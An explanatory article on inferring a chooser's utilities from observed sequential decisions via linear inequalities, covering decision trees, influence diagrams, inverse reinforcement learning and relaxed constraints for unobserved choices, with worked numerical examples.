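# Inferring utilities from sequential choices with linear constraints

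## What is being inferred from a person's choices, and what has to be assumed?

Inferring utilities from sequential choices means working out what someone values by watching them make a series of decisions, each of which affects later ones. The person or system making the decisions is the *chooser*, and whoever tries to work out the chooser's values is the *observer*. The observer sees what the chooser does, but not why. If the observer assumes that the chooser chooses well by the chooser's own standards, every decision rules out some accounts of what the chooser wants. For example, someone who drives past several cheap restaurants to reach an expensive one presumably does not care only about price. In the linear-constraint method, the observer writes each exclusion as an inequality between unknown numbers and keeps every set of numbers that satisfies all the inequalities so far.

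A *decision tree* is a diagram of the chooser's situation. It has decision points, where the branches are the chooser's options; chance points, where the branches are things that might happen, each with a probability; and outcomes, where the branches end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses Ulysses' voyage past the sirens as an example. Ulysses can have his crew tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation, or he can sail unrestrained. Sailing unrestrained leads to a second decision point, where he either stays on the sirens' island for good or carries on home with his dignity intact. This tree has two decision points, three outcomes and no chance points, though a storm that might sink the ship would add one.

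A *strategy* is a plan that names a choice for every decision point, including those the chooser never reaches. Ulysses has four strategies, two of which start with him tied to the mast and differ only in what he would have done had he sailed free.

### Utilities and their scale

A utility is a number that represents how much the chooser wants an outcome. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, describe the plainest way of recording a chooser's values: a vector of real numbers, one for each outcome. This *utility vector* is what the observer is trying to infer. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

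$$EU = \sum_o p(o)\,u(o)$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ and $u(o)$ is its utility.

Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both sets of numbers describe the person's preferences equally well.

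The utilities $u$ and $u' = a\,u + b$ lead to the same choices whenever $a$ is positive. Since the probabilities of an option's outcomes add up to one, replacing $u$ by $u'$ turns an expected utility of $E$ into $aE + b$, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The observer may therefore take any two outcomes that the chooser does not value equally and set the worse one to 0 and the better one to 1 without changing the implied choices, but must know which is worse. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, a student project report from Aalborg University, require only that every utility lie between 0 and 1.

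A utility of 0 is therefore only the starting point the observer chose for the scale, and doesn't mean that the chooser is indifferent to that outcome. The observer also can't compare utilities between people. Two choosers may both assign Bangkok a utility of 3/4, even if one would be thrilled with Cardiff and the other considers it the best of several bad options.

There is also a philosophical dispute about what the inferred utilities describe. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, a preference is a disposition to choose, so a utility vector that fits all of someone's dispositions to choose fully describes their preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choices. The mathematics is the same on both views, but on the second, a utility vector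 is a hypothesis about the person's mind and could be wrong even if it fits every choice.

### Utilities built from parts

Assigning a separate utility to each outcome quickly becomes unmanageable. Chajewska and Koller study decisions about prenatal testing, where an outcome combines the test used (three possibilities), the health of the fetus (two), whether and how the pregnancy ended (three), what the parents know (three) and whether a later pregnancy succeeds (two). That makes 108 outcomes. Simplifying them and removing very unlikely cases leaves 66.

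The usual remedy is to build the utility of an outcome out of *subutilities*, each of which depends on only a few of its attributes. The value of a holiday might be a sum of one term for its cost, one for the weather and one for the hotel. If the prenatal utilities were a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, 9 numbers would be enough instead of 108. That is a strong assumption. Chajewska and Koller report that simple additive structure rarely seems to exist in databases of real people's utilities, and they allow terms to share attributes, which takes more numbers but fits more people.

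In its general form the idea is that an outcome has *features* $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, which the observer can measure, and that its utility is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$. Then

$$EU = \sum_o p(o)\sum_i w_i f_i(o) = \sum_i w_i \Big(\sum_o p(o) f_i(o)\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is the expected amount of feature $i$, which the observer can compute without knowing any utilities. For example, a holiday that costs £400 and has a 70% chance of sunshine has expected utility $0.7\,w_{\text{sun}} + 400\,w_{\text{cost}}$. The only unknowns are the weights, and each is multiplied by a known constant, which is all that "linear" means in the name of the method. The chooser need not value money linearly, because a feature can be the logarithm of the cost or anything else the observer can calculate from the outcome.

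The one-number-per-outcome version is a special case of the feature version, with one feature for each outcome that equals 1 for that outcome and 0 for all others. "Utility vector" can therefore refer to both versions, and the same inequalities apply. Expected utility is linear in the utility vector for a given strategy, but the expected utility of the best available strategy is the largest of several linear expressions and is not itself linear. This causes trouble when the observer has not seen what the chooser would do later.

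### A region instead of an answer

A single linear inequality divides the space of utility vectors along a flat boundary and keeps one side, called a *half-space*. Suppose Amsterdam's utility is still 0 and Cardiff's is still 1, but Bangkok's is unknown again, and so is that of a fourth destination, Dublin. If both unknowns lie between 0 and 1, every candidate utility vector is a point in a square, with Bangkok's utility on the horizontal axis and Dublin's on the vertical axis.

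Suppose the chooser takes a sure trip to Bangkok over a coin toss between Dublin and Amsterdam. Then $u_B \ge \tfrac12 u_D$. The boundary of this inequality is a straight line from the bottom left corner of the square to the middle of the top edge, and the choice rules out the triangle to its left, a quarter of the area. If the chooser later takes Dublin over Bangkok, then $u_D \ge u_B$, which rules out everything below the diagonal. A thin triangle remains between the two lines, also a quarter of the square. This is the *feasible region*, the set of utility vectors consistent with every choice observed so far. It has flat sides and is convex, since any weighted average of two vectors that satisfy all the inequalities also satisfies them. Further observations can only shrink the region or leave it unchanged.

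The observer knows that Bangkok's utility is between half of Dublin's utility and all of it. That range is enough to predict some future choices with certainty, even though the observer might never learn the exact value.

### Choices that recur

Trees suit decisions that happen once. When the same situations recur, as they do for a driver or a robot, the standard model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the chooser is in some state and takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. Each combination of state and action has a reward, which plays the role that utility plays in a tree. A *policy* is a rule that gives the chooser's action in each state, or a probability for each action. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward $h$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^h$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.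 With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The chooser tries to maximize the expected total of discounted rewards, and *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the task of inferring the rewards from the chooser's behaviour.

The problem is closely linked to expected utility because, as *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) points out, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over total rewards. Ordinary IRL also assumes that the chooser cares only about the average total, regardless of how widely the totals vary.

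The counterpart of the feasible region is the *feasible reward set*, which *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes as the entire set of objectives that the chooser may be pursuing. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number changes no choices, so this set is a cone with its tip at zero unless the scale is fixed. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to one. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not fix it in an example where a chooser moves around a grid and the reward has two feature weights. The constraints from a full policy there reduce to two inequalities, $w_0 \le 0$ and $w_1 \le 2.539\,w_0$. Neither weight can be positive, because a chooser who gained from moving around would avoid finishing.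 The inequalities leave a wedge about 21 degrees wide, or about 6% of the possible directions for a pair of weights. Within the wedge, the second feature is at least two and a half times as bad as the first.

### What the observer has to assume

The inequalities depend on assumptions, the first of which is that the chooser maximises expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a chooser's preferences between lotteries always favour the one with the higher expected utility, for some utility function, exactly when those preferences meet four conditions. First, the chooser can compare any two lotteries. Second, the comparisons do not run in circles. Third, no outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be worth taking. Fourth, when two lotteries share a component, that component does not affect which one the chooser prefers. People do break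 these rules, and there are well-known violations of the last one, but an observer who accepts all four does not have to assume expected utility maximisation separately.

The second assumption is that the chooser plans ahead correctly. In a decision tree, the value of an early option depends on what the chooser will do afterwards, so a competent chooser works backwards, finding the best choice at each final decision point and using those answers to evaluate the decisions before them. The observer also has to assume that the chooser wants the same things throughout. This assumption fails for Ulysses, who has the crew tie him up because he foresees that the Sirens' song will change what he wants. An observer who assumes his wishes are constant will conclude that he likes the humiliating homecoming at least as much as the dignified one, when in fact he prefers the dignified one.

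Third, the observer has to know the probabilities the chooser is using. A mountaineer who abandons a climb may have an unusual dread of falling or may simply expect bad weather, and an observer cannot tell which from the decision alone. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a rich enough set of preferences determines both a person's beliefs and their utilities, but his result draws on preferences between all conceivable gambles, and an observer sees only a few real decisions. The method therefore takes beliefs as given and solves only for utilities. Hansen and colleagues require that the observer could draw the chooser's whole decision problem correctly, including the options, with only the utilities missing. If the observer includes an alternative that the chooser did not have or had not noticed, the observer will derive an inequality from a comparison the chooser never made.

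Hansen and colleagues also require, following earlier work, that the chooser not make similar inferences about the observer. If each acts on predictions of the other, both can keep revising their predictions forever.

### Where the method came from

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. The LessWrong wiki lists as one of his motives that humans and animals do not have reward functions that anyone can look up. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. They gave three algorithms, two for an observer who knows the entire policy and one for an observer who has seen only some sample runs. They also pointed out that a great many rewards fit the same behaviour, which is the difficulty researchers have worked on since.

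Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) did the corresponding work for decision trees in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*. According to Hansen and colleagues, they derived linear constraints from the observed decisions, loosened the constraints where later decisions were not observed, and then used a prior probability distribution over utility functions to pick a likely one that satisfied the constraints.

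Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, moved the problem to influence diagrams. An influence diagram shows each decision and each uncertain event once, however many histories might lead up to it. It also has value nodes, whose contributions add up to the total utility (Bielza, Gomez and Shenoy, 2010). A tree grows exponentially with the number of decisions and events, and an influence diagram avoids most of that growth when the same decisions always come in the same order. Nielsen and Jensen also dropped the requirement that a single utility function account for every choice, and treated inconsistent choices as random departures from an underlying utility function.

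AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, and they took an interest in inferring utilities because nobody knows how to write those wants down. The Alignment Forum's *Utility Extraction* entry lists three approaches: generalising from utility functions already collected from other people, refining an estimate by asking the most informative questions, and inferring utilities from observed behaviour. Asking is slow and becomes less reliable as people tire. In the prenatal study, interviewers got through about ten outcomes an hour, and practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers increase after the first few questions. Behaviour can be observed without interviews. The LessWrong version of the entry describes a larger aim, to build human preferences into an AI before a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in its abilities, leaves it pursuing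 goals that differ from ours. Kim and colleagues apply feasible reward sets to a more immediate problem, the fine-tuning of language models, where the people supplying the examples and ratings are imperfect to different degrees.

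## How does an observed decision become a linear inequality?

For a single choice, such as the one between a trip to Bangkok and a coin toss, the observer can immediately write an inequality stating that the chosen option has at least as much expected utility as the rejected one. For a sequence of choices, the observer works backwards through the decision tree, as a competent chooser does when planning, and uses each later choice to determine the expected utility of the earlier options.

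The method is simplest when the observer knows what the chooser does, or would do, at every decision point in the tree. Hansen and colleagues call this a fully observed strategy and treat it before the case in which some choices are missing.

### A job or a course

Suppose a chooser has an offer of job X. They can accept it, or turn it down and apply for a course. They get into the course with probability 0.6, and otherwise get the worst outcome in the tree. If they get in, they then choose between a safe job Y and a gamble, such as joining a start-up, with equal chances of the best outcome and the worst.

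The observer sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, which leaves two unknowns, the utility $x$ of job X and the utility $y$ of job Y. As in the holiday example, the candidate pairs $(x, y)$ fill a square of area 1, with $x$ on the horizontal axis and $y$ on the vertical.

The chooser applies, gets in and takes job Y.

The observer looks at the last decision first. Job Y is worth $y$ and the gamble is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. The chooser preferred job Y, so

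$$y \ge 0.5$$

This removes the bottom half of the square and leaves an area of 0.5. Benabbou and Perny (2017) use inequalities of the same form in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, where they ask people about their preferences directly. If someone prefers a sure outcome to a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $\lambda$ and the worst outcome otherwise, their utility for the sure outcome must be at least $\lambda$.

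Next, the observer replaces the second decision with a chance point at which job Y has probability 1 and the gamble has probability 0. Only the first decision is left. Applying now leads to job Y with probability 0.6 and to the worst outcome with probability 0.4, so it is worth $0.6y$. Accepting job X is worth $x$. The chooser applied, so

$$0.6y \ge x$$

The boundary is a line from the bottom left corner of the square to the point $(0.6, 1)$ on the top edge, and the observer keeps the region to its left. The two inequalities leave a trapezium with corners at $(0, 0.5)$, $(0.3, 0.5)$, $(0.6, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. Its area is $\tfrac12(0.3 + 0.6) \times 0.5 = 0.225$.

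So two choices have ruled out more than three quarters of the square. They also let the observer predict a choice that the chooser never faced. Every point in the trapezium has $y$ greater than $x$, so the chooser would take job Y over job X if offered both.

### The general procedure

In a larger tree the observer needs a way of keeping track of the coefficients. Let $q(n)$ be the list of probabilities of finishing at each outcome, for a chooser who has reached point $n$ and follows the observed strategy from there on. The expected utility at $n$ is then $q(n) \cdot u$, meaning each probability times the matching utility, added up. The observer fills in these lists from the ends of the tree towards the start:

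1. At an outcome, $q$ has a 1 for that outcome and a 0 for every other.
2. At a chance point whose branches lead to points $k$ with probabilities $p_k$, $q(n) = \sum_k p_k\, q(k)$.
3. At a decision point where the chooser takes option $c$, the observer writes one inequality for each rejected option $a$:

$$\big(q(c) - q(a)\big) \cdot u \;\ge\; 0$$

4. The observer then sets $q(n) = q(c)$, which is the replacement of the decision by a chance point, and moves to the decision before it.

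For utilities built from features, expected amounts of each feature replace the probabilities and the weights $w$ replace $u$.

A tree from Benabbou and Perny shows how probabilities combine into coefficients. Its outcomes are amounts, such as profits. In one strategy, the first option leads to one later decision point with probability 0.85 and another with probability 0.15. The option taken at the former yields 13 with probability 0.25 and 6 otherwise, and the option taken at the latter yields 13 with probability 0.1 and 19 otherwise. The coefficient of the utility of 13 is therefore $0.85 \times 0.25 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.2275$. The coefficients for 6 and 19 are 0.6375 and 0.135. The unknown utilities never multiply one another, so the inequality is linear at every decision, including the first.

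A decision point with $m$ options gives $m - 1$ inequalities, and the total is

$$\sum_n (m_n - 1)$$

over all the decision points $n$. The job-and-course tree has two decision points with two options each, hence two inequalities. Hansen and colleagues tested their methods on a much bigger simulated problem, with four decisions and 121 unknown utilities. The decision with five options can arise in 16 situations that might call for different choices, the one with three options in 9, and the two with four options in 64 and 16. An observer who saw all 105 choices would have

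$$16 \times 4 + 9 \times 2 + 64 \times 3 + 16 \times 3 = 322$$

inequalities. Many could turn out to be redundant, so 322 is only an upper limit on the number of flat sides that choices add to the feasible region.

The observer could instead compare the chooser's complete strategy with every other complete strategy, but that problem has about $4 \times 10^{63}$ of them. Benabbou and Perny note that even when every decision has only two options, the number of strategies that could be best for some utilities can grow like $2^{2^d}$ in a tree of depth $d$.

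Comparing options one decision at a time is enough because a bad choice late in the tree makes any plan that contains it worse than some other plan. Benabbou and Perny prove a version of this, showing that if there is always a better option than a given way of continuing from a later decision, there is always a better plan than any full plan that includes it. The probability of reaching the later decision multiplies both sides of the comparison, and the rest of the plan adds the same amount to both, so the order doesn't change. In the example, $y \ge 0.5$ already implies $0.6y \ge 0.3$, so the observer doesn't need a separate inequality to show that applying and taking job Y beats applying and gambling.

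### Why the last decision comes first

Before the observer has looked at the second decision, all they can write for the value of applying is

$$0.6 \times \max(y,\, 0.5)$$

since a competent chooser who gets in will take whichever option is better. As a function of $y$ this is flat up to 0.5 and then slopes upwards, so comparing it with $x$ does not give a single linear inequality. Seeing the chooser take job Y tells the observer that the sloping part applies. Had the chooser gambled instead, the flat part would apply, applying would be worth 0.3, and the first decision would imply $x \le 0.3$.

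An observer who guesses the later choice can rule out the chooser's true utilities. For example, a chooser with $x = 0.25$ and $y = 0.2$ doesn't much like either job. They apply because they intend to gamble if they get in, and $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ is more than 0.25. An observer who sees only the application and assumes the chooser wants job Y will write $0.6y \ge x$. For this chooser that means $0.12 \ge 0.25$, which is false, so the inequality excludes the correct utility vector.

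The order of the decisions matters only for working out the coefficients. Once the observer has all the inequalities, applying them in any order gives the same region.

The example is small enough to list what the observer would infer from each of the four possible strategies:

| First decision | Second decision | Inequalities | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | Job Y | $y \ge 0.5$, $x \le 0.6y$ | 0.225 |
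| Apply | Gamble | $y \le 0.5$, $x \le 0.3$ | 0.150 |
| Job X | Job Y | $y \ge 0.5$, $x \ge 0.6y$ | 0.275 |
| Job X | Gamble | $y \le 0.5$, $x \ge 0.3$ | 0.350 |

The areas of the four regions add up to 1. The regions leave no gaps and overlap only along their edges, because almost every pair of utilities makes exactly one strategy best. The last two rows require knowing what the chooser would have done on a course they never applied for, which the observer cannot learn from watching them accept job X.

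The top two rows together cover everyone who would apply, an area of 0.375. This combined region is not convex, because it contains the points $(0.3, 0)$ and $(0.6, 1)$ but not their midpoint, $(0.45, 0.5)$. An observer who also sees the later choice needs to consider only one of the two convex pieces.

### Ties

The inequalities so far are weak ($\ge$), so they allow the chooser to have been indifferent. Hansen and colleagues use strict inequalities ($>$) because equal utilities for all outcomes would satisfy every weak inequality, whatever the chooser did.

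When all four utilities in the example are unknown, the two inequalities have coefficients $(0,\ 1,\ -0.5,\ -0.5)$ and $(-1,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ 0.4)$, in the order job X, job Y, best, worst. The coefficients in each inequality add up to zero because they are the difference between two lists of probabilities that each add up to one. If all the utilities are equal, the left-hand side of every inequality is therefore 0. With weak inequalities, a vector of equal utilities stays in the feasible region however many choices the observer sees, even though it cannot be used to predict any choice.

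Strict inequalities remove it, but they can also exclude the chooser's real utilities. For example, someone for whom job Y is worth exactly 0.5 might well take the job, which would lead the observer to wrongly infer $y > 0.5$. Weak inequalities never exclude the real utilities of a chooser who maximises expected utility. A tie at a later decision also doesn't cause errors at earlier ones. The tied options are worth the same to this chooser, so the earlier option gets the right value whichever of them the observer substitutes.

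In the example, weak and strict inequalities give feasible regions of the same area, because a boundary line has no area. The distinction matters when the chooser makes opposite choices in the same situation. Suppose the chooser goes through the tree again, applies, gets in and this time gambles. With weak inequalities, the observer concludes that $y$ is exactly 0.5 and $x$ is at most 0.3, so the feasible region shrinks to a line segment. With strict inequalities, the region is empty. Hansen and colleagues point out that opposite choices in the same situation can only mean that the options were equally good or that the chooser has changed. An observer who uses strict inequalities assumes from the start that the options were not equally good.

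Strict inequalities also fail when two options are equivalent for everyone. If two doors lead to the same prizes with the same probabilities, choosing the left one gives $0 > 0$, which no utility vector satisfies. The weak inequality is $0 \ge 0$, which always holds and so rules out no utility vector.

A better way to exclude a chooser who doesn't care about the outcome is to add a constraint that doesn't depend on the choices. Setting the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0 is enough, provided the observer knows which outcomes those are. Lazzati and Metelli, who infer people's attitudes to risk from choices that lead to different total rewards, allow ties between strategies but require a larger total to have a strictly higher utility. For one of their algorithms, they require only that a larger total is no worse, because the algorithm repeatedly moves trial utilities to the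 nearest permitted ones, and there may be no nearest ones if the set of permitted utilities doesn't include its boundary.

### Decision trees and influence diagrams

Chajewska and colleagues worked with decision trees. Hansen and colleagues worked with influence diagrams, which are usually more compact, and called their method FLUF ("FLUF Learning Utility Function"). *Learning Influence Diagram Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Lei, 2020) uses the same kind of set-up, in which the diagram's structure and probabilities are known and past decisions constrain the utilities.

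A numerical example from Hansen and colleagues shows what the diagram saves. The chooser first picks one of two options. An event then has one of two results: the first result has probability 0.3 after option 1 and 0.75 after option 2. The chooser sees the result and picks again between two options, which leads to one of three outcomes with utilities $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. The probabilities of the three outcomes are:

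| Result of the event | Second decision: option 1 | Second decision: option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Second result | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |

In the original example one of the later choices goes unobserved. Suppose instead that the observer sees everything, and that the chooser takes option 2 every time. Subtracting the entries in each row gives the inequalities for the second decision:

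$$-0.3v_1 + 0.2v_2 + 0.1v_3 \ge 0$$

$$0.2v_1 - 0.6v_2 + 0.4v_3 \ge 0$$

For the first decision, the observer averages the right-hand column, with weights 0.75 and 0.25 for option 2 and weights 0.3 and 0.7 for option 1. The outcome probabilities are $(0.15,\ 0.325,\ 0.525)$ and $(0.24,\ 0.19,\ 0.57)$, and the difference between them gives

$$-0.09v_1 + 0.135v_2 - 0.045v_3 \ge 0$$

Unless all three utilities are equal, the last two inequalities can hold only if $v_1$ is the lowest and $v_3$ the highest. If the observer sets $v_1 = 0$ and $v_3 = 1$, these inequalities restrict $v_2$ to between 1/3 and 2/3. The first inequality is redundant. In this example, the observer could infer the worst outcome from the choices and did not have to know it in advance.

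The decision tree for this problem has 39 points: five decision points, ten chance points and 24 outcomes at the ends of the branches. The second decision appears four times, once for each combination of first option and result, so the backward procedure produces five inequalities. Two of them are duplicates, because the first option does not affect the second decision once the chooser has seen the result. The influence diagram has five nodes (two decisions, two events and one for the utilities) and 19 numbers in its tables. The observer needs to consider only the *relevant past* of each decision, which is the earlier decisions and events that can change which option is best. The relevant past of the second decision is just the result of the event, so three inequalities are enough.

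Hansen and colleagues compare FLUF with the tree method of Chajewska and colleagues and conclude that the two produce the same feasible region. Each path through the tree corresponds to one complete setting of the diagram. Chajewska and colleagues express the utility at the end of each path as a weighted sum of subutilities. In FLUF, every cell of every utility table in the diagram is a separate unknown, with a coefficient of 1 in the settings where it applies and 0 elsewhere. If the tree method uses those cells as its subutilities, both methods produce the same inequalities. The calculations differ slightly, since Chajewska and colleagues compute an expected utility at every point in the tree, whereas FLUF does so only at decisions and includes the chance events in those calculations.

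Influence diagrams are not always more compact than trees. Jensen and Nielsen (2012), in *Probabilistic Decision Graphs for Optimization under Uncertainty*, describe them as limited to symmetric problems, in which the same decisions and events come up in the same order whatever has happened before. The job-and-course problem is asymmetric, because someone who accepts job X never has a second decision. Hansen and colleagues get round this restriction by adding artificial decisions and events to the short branches until every branch has the same form, though they admit that the conversion takes some work. Here it would mean four two-way splits and a utility table with 16 cells, while the tree has only five endings. Eight of the cells would be for job X, each with a different combination of things that never happened, and the observer would have to specify that all eight are equal.

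The choice between trees and diagrams therefore depends on the problem. According to Hansen and colleagues, trees are smaller when decisions have long relevant pasts in which many combinations are impossible, while diagrams are smaller when the relevant pasts are short and almost all combinations are possible.

Even with a compact diagram, the calculation can be slow. Hansen and colleagues give both methods the same worst-case running time, which is exponential in the size of the problem and multiplied by the number of unknown utilities, since each utility needs its own coefficient. They abandoned a test on their problem with 121 utilities after FLUF had run for 30 minutes on a 2005 laptop without finishing the first observation.

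## What follows when part of the decision tree was never reached?

An observer usually sees only one path through a decision tree. If the chooser in the job-and-course example accepts job X, or applies for the course and doesn't get in, the observer never learns whether they would have taken job Y or the gamble after the course. In both cases the value of applying remains $0.6 \times \max(y,\ 0.5)$, which is not linear in the unknown utilities, so the backward procedure stops at the first decision. How much this matters depends on whether the unseen decision comes after the option the chooser took or after one they rejected.

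### Intersections and unions

Suppose the chooser accepts job X. Then job X is worth at least as much as applying:

$$x \ge 0.6 \times \max(y,\ 0.5)$$

A number is at least as large as the larger of two others exactly when it is at least as large as both. The observer can therefore write two linear inequalities, $x \ge 0.6y$ and $x \ge 0.3$, and keep the vectors that satisfy both. These vectors form a convex set with an area of 0.625. The method works even though the observer still can't tell whether the chooser prefers job Y to the gamble.

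Now suppose the chooser applies and doesn't get in. The inequality points the other way:

$$x \le 0.6 \times \max(y,\ 0.5)$$

This holds when $x \le 0.6y$ or $x \le 0.3$, or both. The feasible region is now the union of two half-spaces, restricted to the square. It has area 0.375 and is the non-convex region from the previous section, with a dent where the two boundaries meet, so no set of linear inequalities in $x$ and $y$ describes it exactly.

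If the chooser applies again the next year, gets in and takes job Y, the observer learns that $y \ge 0.5$. Then $0.6y$ is at least 0.3, so any vector that satisfies $x \le 0.3$ also satisfies $x \le 0.6y$. The second branch of the union is therefore redundant, which leaves the trapezium of area 0.225. If the chooser had gambled instead, the first branch would have been redundant, leaving a region of area 0.150.

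In an influence diagram, the same hidden decision can appear on both sides of a comparison. *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (2023) notes that a diagram with a single decision-maker who forgets nothing has an equivalent decision tree, so the reasoning for decision trees applies once the observer has collected the terms.

The diagram in the previous section, with three outcomes worth $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, shows how. In the original version of the example, Hansen and colleagues suppose that the chooser takes option 2, the first result occurs, and the chooser takes option 2 again. The observer never learns what they would have done after the second result. Let $A = 0.1v_1 + 0.4v_2 + 0.5v_3$ be the value of what the chooser did after the first result, and let $M$ be the value of the better option after the second. The first decision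 implies

$$0.75A + 0.25M \ \ge\ 0.3A + 0.7M$$

which simplifies to $A \ge M$. The option that the chooser took makes the hidden decision less likely, so after cancelling, the maximum ends up on the rejected side. $A$ must be at least as large as the value of each option after the second result, which gives two linear inequalities:

$$v_3 \ge v_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.2v_1 + 0.3v_2 - 0.1v_3 \ge 0$$

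Hansen and colleagues describe this region as two pieces, one for each possible hidden choice. Together, the pieces form one convex region that fills one ninth of the cube of candidate vectors. With $v_1 = 0$ and $v_3 = 1$, $v_2$ must be at least 1/3. Seeing the chooser take option 2 after the second result would add the upper limit of 2/3 found earlier.

### Bounds in place of the maximum

Chajewska and colleagues avoid unions by using a weaker inequality that is certain to be true, and FLUF does the same. At a hidden decision, the observer takes each utility separately and uses its largest coefficient under any of the hidden options for an option that the chooser took, and its smallest for an option that the chooser rejected.

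In the notation of the backward procedure, each point $n$ now has two lists of coefficients in place of $q(n)$. At a hidden decision with options $a$, the coefficients of utility $i$ are

$$\overline{q}_i(n) = \max_a\, \overline{q}_i(a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underline{q}_i(n) = \min_a\, \underline{q}_i(a)$$

At chance points the observer averages both lists as before, and at observed decisions copies them from the option taken. If the chooser takes option $c$ and rejects option $a$, the *relaxed constraint* is

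$$\big(\overline{q}(c) - \underline{q}(a)\big)\cdot u \ \ge\ 0$$

The maximum and minimum now apply only to known probabilities, so the inequality is linear in the utilities.

In the job-and-course tree, job Y has a coefficient of 1 on $y$, and the gamble has coefficients of 0.5 on the best outcome and 0.5 on the worst. Across these two options, the largest coefficients on $y$, the best outcome and the worst outcome are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the smallest are all 0. The upper bound is calculated as if a chooser who got into the course could have both job Y and the gamble, and the lower bound as if they could have neither. With the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, applying is worth at least 0 and at most $0.6y + 0.3$.

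The relaxed constraints are considerably weaker. When the chooser accepts job X, the relaxed constraint is $x \ge 0$, which rules out nothing, so the feasible area is 1 instead of 0.625. When the chooser applies and doesn't get in, the relaxed constraint is $x \le 0.6y + 0.3$, and the feasible area is 0.6 instead of 0.375.

Any convex region that contains all the possible utilities involves some loss on the chosen side. The tightest such region here is $x \le 0.3y + 0.3$, with an area of 0.45. The rest of the loss comes from picking each coefficient separately.

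The relaxed constraint never excludes the true utility vector, provided that no utility is negative. The true coefficients lie between the lower and upper ones, whatever the chooser would have done at the hidden decision. The upper bound is therefore at least the true value of the option taken, and the lower bound is at most the true value of the option rejected. Since the option taken is worth at least as much as the option rejected, the upper bound is at least as large as the lower bound, as the constraint requires.

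This argument fails when utilities are negative, because a larger coefficient on a negative number gives a smaller product. Suppose the observer sets the worst outcome to −1 and the best to 0, and shifts $x$ and $y$ down by 1. The chooser's preferences stay the same, but on the original scale the constraint from an application becomes $x \le 0.6y - 0.3$. This leaves an area of only 0.075 and excludes most of the people who would apply. Setting the worst outcome to 1 and the best to 2 is safe but nearly useless, since the constraint becomes $x \le 0.6y + 0.9$. The starting point of the scale doesn't affect exact constraints, because their coefficients add up to zero, but it does affect relaxed ones. The tightest safe choice here is to set the worst outcome to 0.

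Strict inequalities also no longer reliably exclude a chooser who values every outcome equally. If all the utilities are 0.5, the relaxed constraint from an application holds as a strict inequality.

In the three-outcome example the relaxation loses everything that the first decision could have revealed. FLUF puts separate bounds on the two options, so it doesn't use the fact that the same hidden decision follows both. Working from the probability tables gives the relaxed constraint

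$$0.05v_1 + 0.285v_2 + 0.235v_3 \ge 0$$

which every non-negative vector satisfies. Hansen and colleagues print the coefficients as −0.07, 0.315 and 0.205, after leaving out a factor of 0.7 and using the wrong option after the first result. Their version doesn't help either, because the constraint from the second decision already implies it. The observer is left with half the cube instead of a ninth.

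The surplus includes utility vectors that contradict what the observer saw. One has $v_2 = 1$ and the other two utilities at 0. A chooser with those utilities would get 0.61 from option 1 at the first decision and 0.475 from option 2, so they would never have taken option 2.

Hansen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran FLUF 30 times on a simulated chooser with fixed preferences, for 200 observations each time. After each observation, they checked whether the utility vector FLUF had selected from its region reproduced the choices observed so far. About 20% of the time, the vector got at least one of the two decisions wrong, and this rate didn't improve after the first 20 observations. Any vector from the exact region would have reproduced all the observed choices.

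### The cost of an exact answer

In the exact method, the observer considers every way of filling in the hidden choices. For each one, the observer writes the inequalities under which those choices are best, adds the exact inequality for the decision they saw, and keeps the vectors that satisfy all of them. The feasible region is the union of the results. For the failed application, it consists of the trapezium, where the chooser would have taken job Y, and the rectangle, where they would have gambled.

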